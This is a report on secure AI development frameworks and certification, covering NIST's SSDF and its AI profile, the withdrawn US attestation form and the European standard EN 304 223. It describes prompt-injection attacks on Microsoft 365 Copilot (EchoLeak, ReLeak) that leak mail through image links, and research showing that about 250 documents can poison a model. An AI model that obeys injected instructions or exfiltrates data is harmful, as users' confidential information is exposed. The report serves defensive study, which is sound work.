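# Secure AI development frameworks, AI security posture management and the case for certification

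## Background: vulnerabilities, secure development and certification

Secure AI development is the branch of computer security that deals with building and running AI systems that attackers cannot easily misuse. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published frameworks, which are organised sets of recommended or required practices. Vendors sell tools that inspect AI systems already in use, and auditors and specialist bodies certify AI products or the companies behind them. Buyers want to know whether certified systems suffer fewer break-ins or whether their suppliers only keep better records.

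A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. An incident is an event in which someone compromises or misuses a system or its data. A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can change a model or checking the origin of a software package.

### An assistant and the ways into it

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant. When an employee types a question, the software searches internal documents and mail for relevant passages and pastes them into the model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer. The assistant can also send email on the employee's behalf.

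Many security problems in AI systems have little to do with AI. A developer leaves the password to the document store in a public code repository, or the assistant depends on an outdated package whose maintainers fixed a dangerous flaw a year ago. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) classified 753 security posts by developers of open-source AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They counted 945 mentions of problems in systems and ordinary software, 339 in outside packages and services, 164 in models and 77 in data. The largest single type of problem, with 325 mentions, is incompatible files, frameworks and packages, which many engineers would call bugs and leave out of a security count. Even without these, conventional software problems, including those in outside packages and services, outnumber model and data problems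 by about four to one. The counts may understate model problems, because developers only post about what they notice and a poisoned model is harder to notice than a crash.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that fixes were scarcer for AI problems. They recorded roughly one solution for every two conventional problems, but only one for every six problems in models and data.

The best-known vulnerability that AI adds is prompt injection, in which text, often hidden in a document or web page, makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an outsider emails an employee whose AI assistant can search their email. Days later, the employee asks the assistant about a project, the search retrieves the outsider's email as relevant, and the model treats a sentence in it as a command.

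*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a serious vulnerability found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's mail and files. An email worded as a routine business request could get Copilot to place confidential text inside the web address of an image. The user's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its finders published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so as far as anyone knows it never led to an incident.

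The fix closed one path but left the underlying weakness. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a post for the network-security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email without the user clicking anything. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one leaked data through images, another through files that Copilot created, and the third through the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Cato had reported all three by 20 August, and Microsoft closed the last on 15 November. Cato knew of no exploitation this time either. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so even customers with excellent security habits could not have installed them sooner.

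David C's 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely stopped SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database through a channel that it never interprets as commands. A language model has no such channel, because it receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Filters and special training make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

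There is some evidence that criminals use prompt injection, but not much. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found a phishing campaign with a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a sweep of the public web for known injection patterns. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

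Data poisoning works earlier, on the examples a model learns from. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct from indirect poisoning. In direct poisoning, someone alters the training set itself, as when an insider mislabels images or a thief uses a leaked password to edit stored data. In indirect poisoning, someone plants text on the open web and waits for a developer to collect it. If the company trains its assistant further on old customer emails, any past customer could have sent a malicious one. The effect of a poisoned example stays in the model, unlike an injected instruction, which acts only when the assistant reads it.

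An attacker seems to need only a small number of malicious examples to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to a similar degree, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. People had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. This evidence doesn't show whether a fixed number is still enough for models far larger than 13 billion parameters.

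Model weights can also leak. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output, so anyone who copies them has the model. A company that rents its model from a supplier depends mostly on the supplier to protect the weights. If the company has trained its own version on internal documents, someone who steals the weights may also recover confidential passages that the model memorised.

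### Security work from design to retirement

A secure development lifecycle assigns security work to each stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The European baseline standard EN 304 223 uses the same stages.

At the design stage, designers decide what the assistant may do. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule the assistant could still summarise a stranger's email, but while doing so it could not open the finance folder or send mail, because the stranger could do neither. The rule makes the assistant somewhat less convenient, but it works without anybody having to recognise the attack.

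During development, engineers check where their components come from. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used AI package, in which attackers published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on the machines of everyone who installed them. Models and datasets need the same care as code. Google recommends recording the origin of each so that engineers who later discover a bad component can trace which models it affected. For companies that train models, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls from the American research institute RAND, also includes isolating the training environment to protect against model theft.

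Settings chosen at deployment can make a system vulnerable. In the sample that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one post described how users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet by copying a start-up option they did not understand. The exposed machines ran the same code as the safe ones. For the company's assistant, the equivalent task is to check before launch who can reach it and which folders and mailboxes it can open.

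During maintenance, staff install updates and watch the logs. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so repeated failed attempts by the assistant to use its email tool may be an early warning. When the assistant is retired, someone has to cancel its passwords and delete its document index, stored conversations and any specially trained weights. This cleanup is easy to forget because the team has usually moved on to the replacement by then.

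AI can have three distinct roles in these stages. In the company's assistant, AI is part of the product. AI may also have written the product's code, and it can write bad code. One developer in the same sample complained that a code-generating model produced applications with known vulnerabilities. Finally, attackers may use AI to draft convincing emails or search software for flaws.

Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. The phishing emails Barracuda described are attacks on an AI product, but a person could have written them without AI. Barracuda also described poisoned web documentation that could lead a coding assistant to insert a password-stealing line into a program's login code. The finished program might contain no AI, in which case a test of AI products would not cover it.

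### Frameworks, tools, attestations and certificates

Secure development frameworks, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe good practice but provide no check on whether, or how well, a supplier follows it. Inspection tools, such as those for AI security posture management (AI-SPM), continuously list an organisation's actual AI systems and check their configuration, access rights and data exposure. However, the results go to the organisation that runs the tool, and its customers do not normally see them.

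An attestation is a formal statement, addressed to outsiders, that something meets specified requirements. Either the supplier (self-attestation) or an outside auditor can make it. Certification is the narrower term. *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, quotes the standard definition: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". The third party must be independent of the supplier and, according to Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, of the interests of users. Electropedia's entry on first-party attestation rejects the word "self-certification" because it blurs the distinction between a supplier's attestation and a third party's. "Conformity assessment" covers the whole range, from a supplier's own check to outside testing.

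None of these statements is a warranty. Under the IEC definition, the assurance an attestation provides carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

SOC 2, which comes up often when companies buy software, is an accountant's report on a service company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type II report also covers their operation over a period, often three to twelve months. The company's management describes the system and chooses the controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them. The result is an attestation report, though vendors often call it a certification on their sales pages.

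ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the routines an organisation uses to identify its risks, choose controls and review both. A certification body audits those routines, typically issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a shorter audit. The organisation defines the scope, so the certificate may cover only one product line.

Certification schemes differ most in what the examiner looks at. Applied to the company's assistant, the main kinds would work as follows.

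| Object of the examination | What the examiner looks at | What the examiner can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Management system (as in ISO/IEC 27001) | Whether the company has working routines for finding and treating the assistant's risks | A bad decision that followed the routine |
| Controls over a period (as in SOC 2 Type II) | Records showing, for example, that departing staff lost their access on time | An attack that none of the chosen controls addresses |
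| Product | The design and documents, and sometimes the code, of a particular version | Later changes, or unsafe settings at a customer's site |
| Tested behaviour | What the assistant does when testers feed it hostile emails and documents | Attacks that the testers did not try |

It also matters who examines the system. A supplier knows its own system best but has the strongest reason to pass it. A large customer can send its own inspectors, but few customers are large enough to insist on this. An independent auditor knows less about the system than the supplier but more than the customer, and the company under audit usually pays its fee. Accreditation, in which another body checks the certifiers, exists partly to discourage auditors from being lenient.

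### From a certificate to fewer incidents

For certification to reduce incidents, a chain of five links has to hold.

1. The standard names useful controls. This is harder than it sounds. When the finders of EchoLeak got data out of Copilot, Microsoft already had a detector for injected instructions, a filter for outgoing links and a list of permitted image sources. An auditor with a checklist could have ticked all of them.

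2. Firms adopt controls that they would not otherwise have had. If careful firms seek certificates and careless ones stay away, certified firms will report fewer incidents even where certification changed nothing. This is a selection effect, a difference between the groups that existed before anyone was certified.

3. The audit detects absence. A company may have a written policy that old accounts lose access to the assistant within a day, and hundreds of old accounts that still work. An auditor who reads the policy will pass the company, while one who tries the accounts will not.

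4. The controls persist after the audit. AI products change quickly, and Faisal points out that as Copilot gained the ability to render images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave. An audit from before such a change describes a system that no longer exists.

5. Attackers do not simply move to another route. If the company closes off injection by email, an attacker who wants its documents can still try the outdated package or the leaked password. Certification might then alter the kind of incident without altering the number.

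Certification prevents an incident only if all five links hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others. Certification would then prevent about a third of the incidents it was meant to prevent, since 0.8 to the fifth power is roughly 0.33. If any link were weaker, that share would be lower, and strong evidence for one link, such as a rigorous audit, cannot make up for a standard that lists the wrong controls. Comparing the incident rates of certified and uncertified firms would test all the links together, but only if the two groups were alike before certification.

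## The NIST framework and the US supplier attestation withdrawn in 2026

The main US guide to secure development is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST publishes as SP 800-218. Version 1.1 came out in February 2022 and covers software of every kind. NIST added a supplement for AI models in July 2024. That year federal agencies also began collecting signed statements from their software suppliers confirming that they followed practices from the framework. The White House ended the requirement to collect them in January 2026.

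### The four groups of practices

The framework has four groups of practices, which NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* lists along these lines:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) is about getting people, processes and tools ready, for example by training developers and deciding who is responsible for security.
- Protect the Software (PS) is about keeping intruders from reading or altering the code and other components.
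- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) covers design, coding, review and testing before release.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers finding the flaws that remain after release, fixing them and preventing similar ones.

Each practice contains one or more tasks, and most tasks come with examples and with references to older standards. Practice PS.1, for instance, is to protect code from unauthorised access and tampering. Its only task, PS.1.1, is to store code so that only the people, tools and services that need access have it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the next version, gives six examples of how to do this, including recording every change against an individual's account and having the code's owner approve any change by anyone else.

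No company has to follow any of the examples. NIST intends the framework as a starting point, not a checklist, and expects each company to choose practices according to its risks, costs and what is feasible. Booth and colleagues also leave each organisation to define terms such as "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured".

This flexibility lets a bank and a two-person start-up use the same document. It also lets two suppliers truthfully claim to follow the SSDF while doing very different amounts of work. An outside auditor would have no fixed criteria for failing either of them unless someone first turned the framework into specific requirements.

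The practices come from earlier guides by software industry groups such as BSA, OWASP and SAFECode, so they reflect what experienced engineers already thought was useful. NIST claims only that following them "should help" suppliers release software with fewer vulnerabilities, limit the harm from the ones they miss and deal with the causes. This claim rests on expert judgement, and measuring the effect would require experiments or comparisons between companies.

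### The 2024 profile for generative AI

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed NIST to adapt the framework to generative AI and to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The result was *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), also known as SP 800-218A. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the document on its website.

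SP 800-218A is a profile, a version of the framework with additions for one particular use, and developers need the general framework as well. The main reason for a separate profile is that AI blurs the line between code and data. Engineers can track every change to ordinary source code, but a model's final weights exist only after training, and recording everything that shaped them is much harder. Booth and colleagues advise companies to apply secure practices as far as they can and to document what those practices do not cover.

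The profile has 48 tasks. Six of them are not in version 1.1 of the framework:

| New task | Priority | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Monitor software in the development environment for suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protect the data used for training and testing from unauthorised access and changes |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way |
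| PW.3.1 | High | Analyse data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and sameness before using it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Track where data came from, and record which data have no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples, meaning inputs made to mislead the model, in training and testing |

The other 42 tasks come from the general framework, and 32 of those have AI-specific advice. The advice has three grades: recommendations (things a company should do), considerations (things it should think about doing) and notes.

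The profile recommends checking the origin and integrity of training data before use, then cleaning it by methods such as filtering and anomaly detection. It also suggests human review of the data. These steps are sensible, but the profile sets no target for how much poisoned data a company should catch. Since 250 malicious documents can be enough to compromise a model, screening would have to be very thorough. Booth and colleagues seem to expect some bad data to get through, because they also suggest keeping the training data so that engineers can investigate problems later.

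The advice on weights is stricter. Companies should store weights separately from training data, limit who can access them and monitor them continuously for changes. Access should be indirect, so that a program can send the model a question and get an answer but cannot copy the file. Depending on the risk, a company might add encryption, digital signatures, a rule that two people must approve any access, or computers with no network connection. The profile only suggests that companies consider preventing all human access to the weights, perhaps because few could work that way. It also covers reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Companies should store these apart from the main model and its data, since someone who altered a reward model could change what the main model learns to do.

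The profile lists several testing methods, including penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Companies should scan models they get from elsewhere for malicious content, and retest their own models whenever they retrain them or add new data sources. After release they should keep scanning and testing, mostly by automated means, and audit the models periodically. The profile does not specify how many attacks a tester should try or how many may succeed.

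During development, companies should monitor their training systems, changes to stored models and any passwords left in plain text. After release, they should log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs. If the model is an assistant that reads company mail, the logs would fill up with confidential messages and become another target for theft.

If monitoring reveals a serious flaw, the company may have to withdraw the model. The profile therefore recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and suggests being ready to continue without the model at any time. This preparation matters more for AI than for most software because removing a poisoned example from a model may require retraining it, which can be slow and expensive.

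### Priorities, audience and scope

Booth and colleagues give every task a priority. High-priority tasks are critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks are beneficial but generally no more important than most others. By a count of the profile's table, 21 tasks are high, 22 are medium and only 5 are low. This ranking would be little help to a small company that can do only ten tasks well, but NIST describes the priorities as a starting point from which organisations should set their own.

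Some of the ratings are debatable. Documenting security settings for administrators, for example, is rated a medium priority, and the only AI-specific advice is a note that developers can do it earlier. Yet the ComfyUI users who exposed their installations to the internet had copied a setting they did not understand.

The profile addresses model producers, which develop their own models; system producers, which build software that uses a model; and acquirers, which buy the finished product. A company that buys an assistant off the shelf is an acquirer. If it instead builds the assistant around a rented model, it is a system producer, and if it also trains that model on its own documents, it takes on some of a model producer's work. When several organisations share the work, the profile suggests a contract that specifies who does each task and how each party will attest that it has done so.

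The profile covers development from collecting data to building a model into other software, but it leaves a large gap by stopping before the system is deployed or operated. One partial exception is that it includes logging a released model's inputs and outputs, which is arguably part of operating it. The European standard EN 304 223 does cover deployment and maintenance. The profile also leaves out most of data governance, along with risks such as privacy, bias and intellectual property, for which NIST has other guides.

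The gap includes some of the most important decisions about the company's assistant, such as which mailboxes and folders it can open and whether it can send email without approval. It also includes the rule that an assistant should lose privileges when it reads a stranger's text. The profile's recommendations about limiting access cover who can reach the model, its weights and the training systems. None of the AI-specific recommendations limits what the finished assistant can reach.

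It comes closest when it recommends that developers check and clean inputs and outputs, and suggests that models not make significant security decisions without a person involved. Input and output filters help, but EchoLeak showed that an attacker can get past several at once.

The profile does not distinguish between human-written and AI-written code. Booth and colleagues assume that developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. This principle is reasonable but may be hard to follow when AI produces code much faster than people can review it.

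### Three tasks applied to the company's assistant

Suppose the company builds its own assistant around a downloaded model and trains the model further on old customer emails. It would need evidence to show outsiders that it followed the profile. The framework covers this in task PO.3.3, which is to set up development tools to record security work. These records can show that the work took place, but finding out whether it was any good usually takes a separate test.

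PW.3.1, for example, is the task of analysing data before training. The company might discard emails from senders it cannot identify, search the rest for text that looks like instructions to a model, and have someone read a sample. The natural record is a dated report of how many emails the team examined and which it rejected. The report should include a cryptographic hash of the final dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so that an auditor can confirm the team trained on the emails it screened.

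To test the screening, a colleague outside the team could slip 50 harmless emails, written to resemble poisoned ones, into the collection beforehand. If the team caught 45 of them, its catch rate would be 90%. Even at that rate, an attacker who needed to get 250 emails through would have to send only about 2,500, and sending email is cheap. This estimate assumes that the attacker's emails are as easy to spot as the test ones and that the figure of 250 applies to this kind of further training, neither of which is certain.

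PS.1.3, protecting the weights, is easier to check. The records would be a list of the accounts that can read the file, a log of each time someone opened it, and a hash of the file taken the day training ended. An auditor could try to copy the file from an ordinary employee's account and compare the original hash with that of the copy now in use. These checks take an afternoon and give fairly clear answers, but they would not reveal an administrator who misuses legitimate access.

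PW.8.2 is the task of testing for vulnerabilities and recording the results. Suppose the company's testers send the assistant 200 hostile emails in March, and three emails get it to reveal confidential text. The developers fix the three problems. In May another team connects the assistant to the finance folder. The profile recommends retesting whenever developers add data sources, which presumably includes this case.

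An auditor could check this by comparing the dates of the test reports and system changes. If the latest test is from March and the system has changed since, the company has missed a test. However, the auditor could not use the profile to decide whether three successes in 200 was acceptable. The company has completed the task once it has recorded the problems and its recommendations, even if a more persistent tester would have found twenty more problems.

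### Version 1.2 and NIST's other work on AI security

NIST published the draft of SSDF version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, in response to a June 2025 executive order that asked for more guidance on secure and reliable software. The draft adds two practices and revises many of the examples.

PO.6 is a practice for continuous improvement, with three tasks. Companies should update their development environments as new threats and tools appear, look for new methods that prevent errors, and improve how they respond to vulnerabilities. The examples include adopting a programming language that makes a whole class of flaws impossible and revisiting past decisions not to fix something. Revisiting these decisions is useful for AI products, since a decision that was reasonable when an assistant could only answer questions may be a bad one once the assistant can send email.

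The draft's PS.4 has four tasks for making updates reliable. Suppliers should test every release thoroughly, send it to a few customers before the rest, and provide a way to return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Ideally, they should also let customers control when they update, although this allows customers to delay security fixes as well as faulty updates.

Version 1.2 still appears to be a draft. NIST had planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but in mid-April its page on the framework still showed version 1.1 as final, and the publications NIST listed between late August and mid-November do not include a final version 1.2. The 2024 AI profile builds on version 1.1, so it contains neither of the new practices.

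NIST is also working on two projects that could fill some of the gap around deployment. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies to AI NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing security risks in any organisation. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The company in the example would need the guidance on securing AI systems for its assistant, and it would need the guidance on resisting attackers even if it had no AI.

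The Cyber AI Profile is at an early stage. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) reports that participants discussed, among other topics, how to keep the profile stable over time and the need for consistent terms. NIST held more working sessions in the spring and had said it would release a fuller public draft in 2026. That draft does not appear in the announcements from late August to 2 December in NIST's *News & Updates*.

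The second project is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project's name changed in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The overlays cover the same five uses as before, so the new name does not mean they are for more powerful systems.

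Overlays could be more useful to an auditor than the SSDF because they would set out specific controls for each kind of system, including systems in use. But there is little to audit against so far. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that make forecasts or classify things. The company would need the overlay for assistants, but there is no draft of it on the project page yet.

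### What suppliers had to sign

The SSDF is voluntary, but for a while the US government used its buying power to push suppliers towards it. The policy began with an executive order of May 2021, a few months after the discovery of an attack on the software company SolarWinds. The attackers had broken into the system where SolarWinds built its software and hidden malicious code in an update. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, installed the update, as security experts usually advise.

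In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-22-18. It told agencies to get an attestation of secure development from their software suppliers. OMB also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a common form based on practices from the SSDF, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The final form came out in March 2024. Agencies had about three months to collect it for critical software and six months for the rest.

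A supplier that signed the form made four main statements:

1. It developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring.
2. It made a good-faith effort to maintain trusted sources of code, using automated tools or comparable processes.
3. It kept records of where its own code and outside components came from, as far as feasible.
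4. It used automated tools or comparable processes to look for vulnerabilities, had a process for dealing with them before release, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders.

The chief executive or an employee with the authority to bind the company had to sign the form. Lying to the federal government on such a form can be a crime. A supplier that could not make one of the statements could explain what it did instead and submit a plan for meeting the requirement.

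The normal procedure was self-attestation, in which the supplier signed a statement about its own practices and no auditor checked for missing controls. A supplier could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor, and an agency could ask for more evidence, such as a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. If neither happened, the agency relied on the supplier's signed statement alone.

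The attestation's wording was also loose. Phrases such as "good-faith effort" and "comparable processes" make it hard to prove that a statement was false. A supplier with a large security team and one that ran a free scanning tool before each release could both have signed honestly.

The form was even less informative about AI, because it drew on the general framework and had no statements about training data, model weights or prompt injection. The supplier of an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak could have truthfully attested to every statement, since the form mostly covered how the supplier built and checked its code, and EchoLeak depended on how the finished product handled a stranger's email.

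### The withdrawal in January 2026

On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the policy in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) calls the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also says the policy distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware.

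Agencies must now set their own software and hardware policies according to their risks, and must still keep a complete inventory of both. They may continue to use the attestation form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide an SBOM on request. The memorandum advises them to ask for a list of what is running in cloud services. It also refers agencies to the SSDF, which remains in use as guidance although the general duty to collect signed attestations has ended.

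"Burdensome" is plausible but hard to assess, because Vought gives no figures for what the form cost suppliers or agencies. It was probably cheap to complete for a company that already kept good records. A careful company without them may have spent a lot on lawyers and paperwork before its chief executive would sign, while a careless one could sign the same day. If so, the companies that took the form seriously bore most of the cost, which is a weakness of self-attestation.

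Supporters of the old policy can argue that the alternative may be worse. A supplier that sells to twenty agencies could fill in one form for all of them, but may now have to answer twenty different sets of questions. The common form also guaranteed that every agency asked for at least something. Large agencies have the staff to write good requirements themselves, but small ones may now copy somebody else's or ask for very little.

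They can also argue that requiring a signature changes behaviour even without inspection. A chief executive who could face legal trouble over a false statement has a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. It seems likely that at least a few learned this way that it was not, but the memorandum contains no evidence either way.

The word "unproven" is fair in that a signed form is weak evidence of secure software. But Vought cites no study showing that attestation failed to change suppliers' practices, and no evidence that separate policies at each agency will work better, so the same criticism applies to the new approach. It might still be better, particularly if agencies use their freedom to test products themselves.

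To evaluate the old policy properly, researchers would need to compare suppliers that had to sign with similar ones that sold only to private customers, before and after 2024. The staggered deadlines do not help much, since the deadline for critical software came only about three months before the one for other software. Agencies also collected the forms for less than two years, and a change in how a company develops software can take longer than that to show up in its products.

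A simple count of published vulnerabilities would be a poor measure of the form's effect. A supplier that starts scanning its code because of the form will probably find and publish more vulnerabilities at first, so it would look worse than a supplier that never checked. Better measures would be the time a supplier takes to fix serious flaws and the number of attacks that begin in its development systems, as the one on SolarWinds did. Such attacks are rare, though, so a study would need many suppliers to detect even a large effect.

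## EN 304 223, the European baseline standard for AI security

EN 304 223 is a European Standard that sets minimum security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted it on 8 December 2025. Unlike the NIST profile for generative AI, it covers systems in use as well as systems under development, and it assigns its requirements to particular kinds of organisation. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard.

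### From joint guidelines to a European Standard

The standard began as *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines are for companies that build AI systems and describe what a careful company does, in sentences such as "You treat logs as sensitive data". They place most of the responsibility on suppliers of AI components, because their customers usually cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. An auditor could verify little against these guidelines, because many of the checks and controls only have to be "appropriate".

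The British government then rewrote the advice as numbered provisions in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code is voluntary but uses the vocabulary of formal standards, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The government had consulted on a draft for about three months in 2024. Of the 123 responses, 80% supported the approach and 11% opposed it, according to the NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Respondents mainly wanted more help implementing the code, so the government commissioned a guide. It also added a principle on retiring AI systems and a new role, the data custodian.

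These figures measure the code's popularity among people who chose to respond. At that stage, nobody could have had evidence that it prevents break-ins.

ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, which it announced in April 2025 as having 13 principles and 72 "trackable" principles under them (ETSI, 2025). According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then gave feedback on the text before it became EN 304 223. Little of the wording changed in the process. The standard itself, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, a phrase left over from the British document.

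National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The UK government had promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to match, but in May 2026 the code's web page showed no change since January 2025.

### Thirteen principles in five phases

By a count of the standard's text, 49 of the 72 provisions contain at least one "shall". The other 23 are only recommendations.

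| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users and others affected | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 8 | 3 |
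| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

In the design phase, organisations have to train their staff in AI security and assess whether they need an AI system. They also have to model the threats to the system, and repeat this whenever someone adds or changes a setting. This last requirement might have helped the ComfyUI users who exposed their machines by copying a start-up option. Human oversight is mostly a recommendation. The one binding provision applies where a company relies on oversight to control a risk, for example by having an employee approve the assistant's outgoing email. The company then needs technical measures that make the approval work.

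The development phase includes separate environments for training, plans for handling incidents, and a public policy on how outsiders can report flaws. Companies that use a poorly documented model have to justify the choice in writing. Developers have to document where they got any public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The standard recommends recording at least the web address and the date.

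Deployment has only five provisions, mostly about what users should know, such as where their data goes and how the system can fail. The standard also requires testing before launch, but lists it under development.

The standard's requirements are weakest in the maintenance phase. Developers must supply security updates where possible and plan for cases where they cannot, and operators must keep logs. But the standard only recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again, so an audit can go out of date quickly. The requirement to repeat threat modelling after a change of settings partly compensates for this, but threat modelling is a paper analysis and may miss problems that testing would find.

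When a company retires a system, it has to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely and involve the data custodians.

The introduction to EN 304 223 lists prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it by name. They cover it only in general terms, as one kind of adversarial attack.

### Developers, system operators and data custodians

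A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys one in its own infrastructure, maintains it, or does either for a client. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One organisation can hold several roles.

If the company in the running example builds its assistant around a rented model, the model's supplier is a developer. The company is also a developer, because it created the assistant, and it is the system operator. Its data custodians are probably the people who decide who can open each mailbox and folder. If the company bought a finished assistant instead, it would still be the custodian of its own documents but would have to rely on the supplier for most of the developer's work.

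Some duties clearly belong to one role. Developers document the model and supply updates, operators keep the logs, and custodians ensure the system's use suits the sensitivity of its data. Many other provisions name developers and operators together without dividing the work. When the developer and operator are separate companies, each can assume the other is doing the work, so they need to specify in their contract who does what.

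Developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must also tell the operators, who must tell the users (5.1.3-2). Prompt injection is surely such a threat, since David C warns that it may never be fully fixed. The supplier of an assistant that reads email should therefore tell its customers that a stranger might take control of the assistant by sending a message. This is more useful than a general promise of security, because customers who know about the problem can keep the assistant away from their most sensitive folders.

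### What an auditor could check

In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* (Hall), an official at the department behind the British code describes the requirements as "clear, testable", which is true of some of them.

The provision on cryptographic hashes (5.2.4-1.2) has about the clearest test. It requires developers to release hashes for the model components they make available to others. An auditor can download a component, compute its hash and compare the result with the published one. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, provided that an attacker could not also have replaced the published hash. The test does not check the file's original contents, so a model poisoned during training would pass.

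The asset inventory (5.2.1-1) takes more work to audit. Developers, operators and custodians have to keep a comprehensive list of their assets, including how these connect to one another. An auditor can easily see whether the list exists, but has to look for missing assets to check that it is comprehensive. For example, if the auditor picks 20 AI services from the company's cloud bills and finds only 17 in the inventory, the company knows which three to add.

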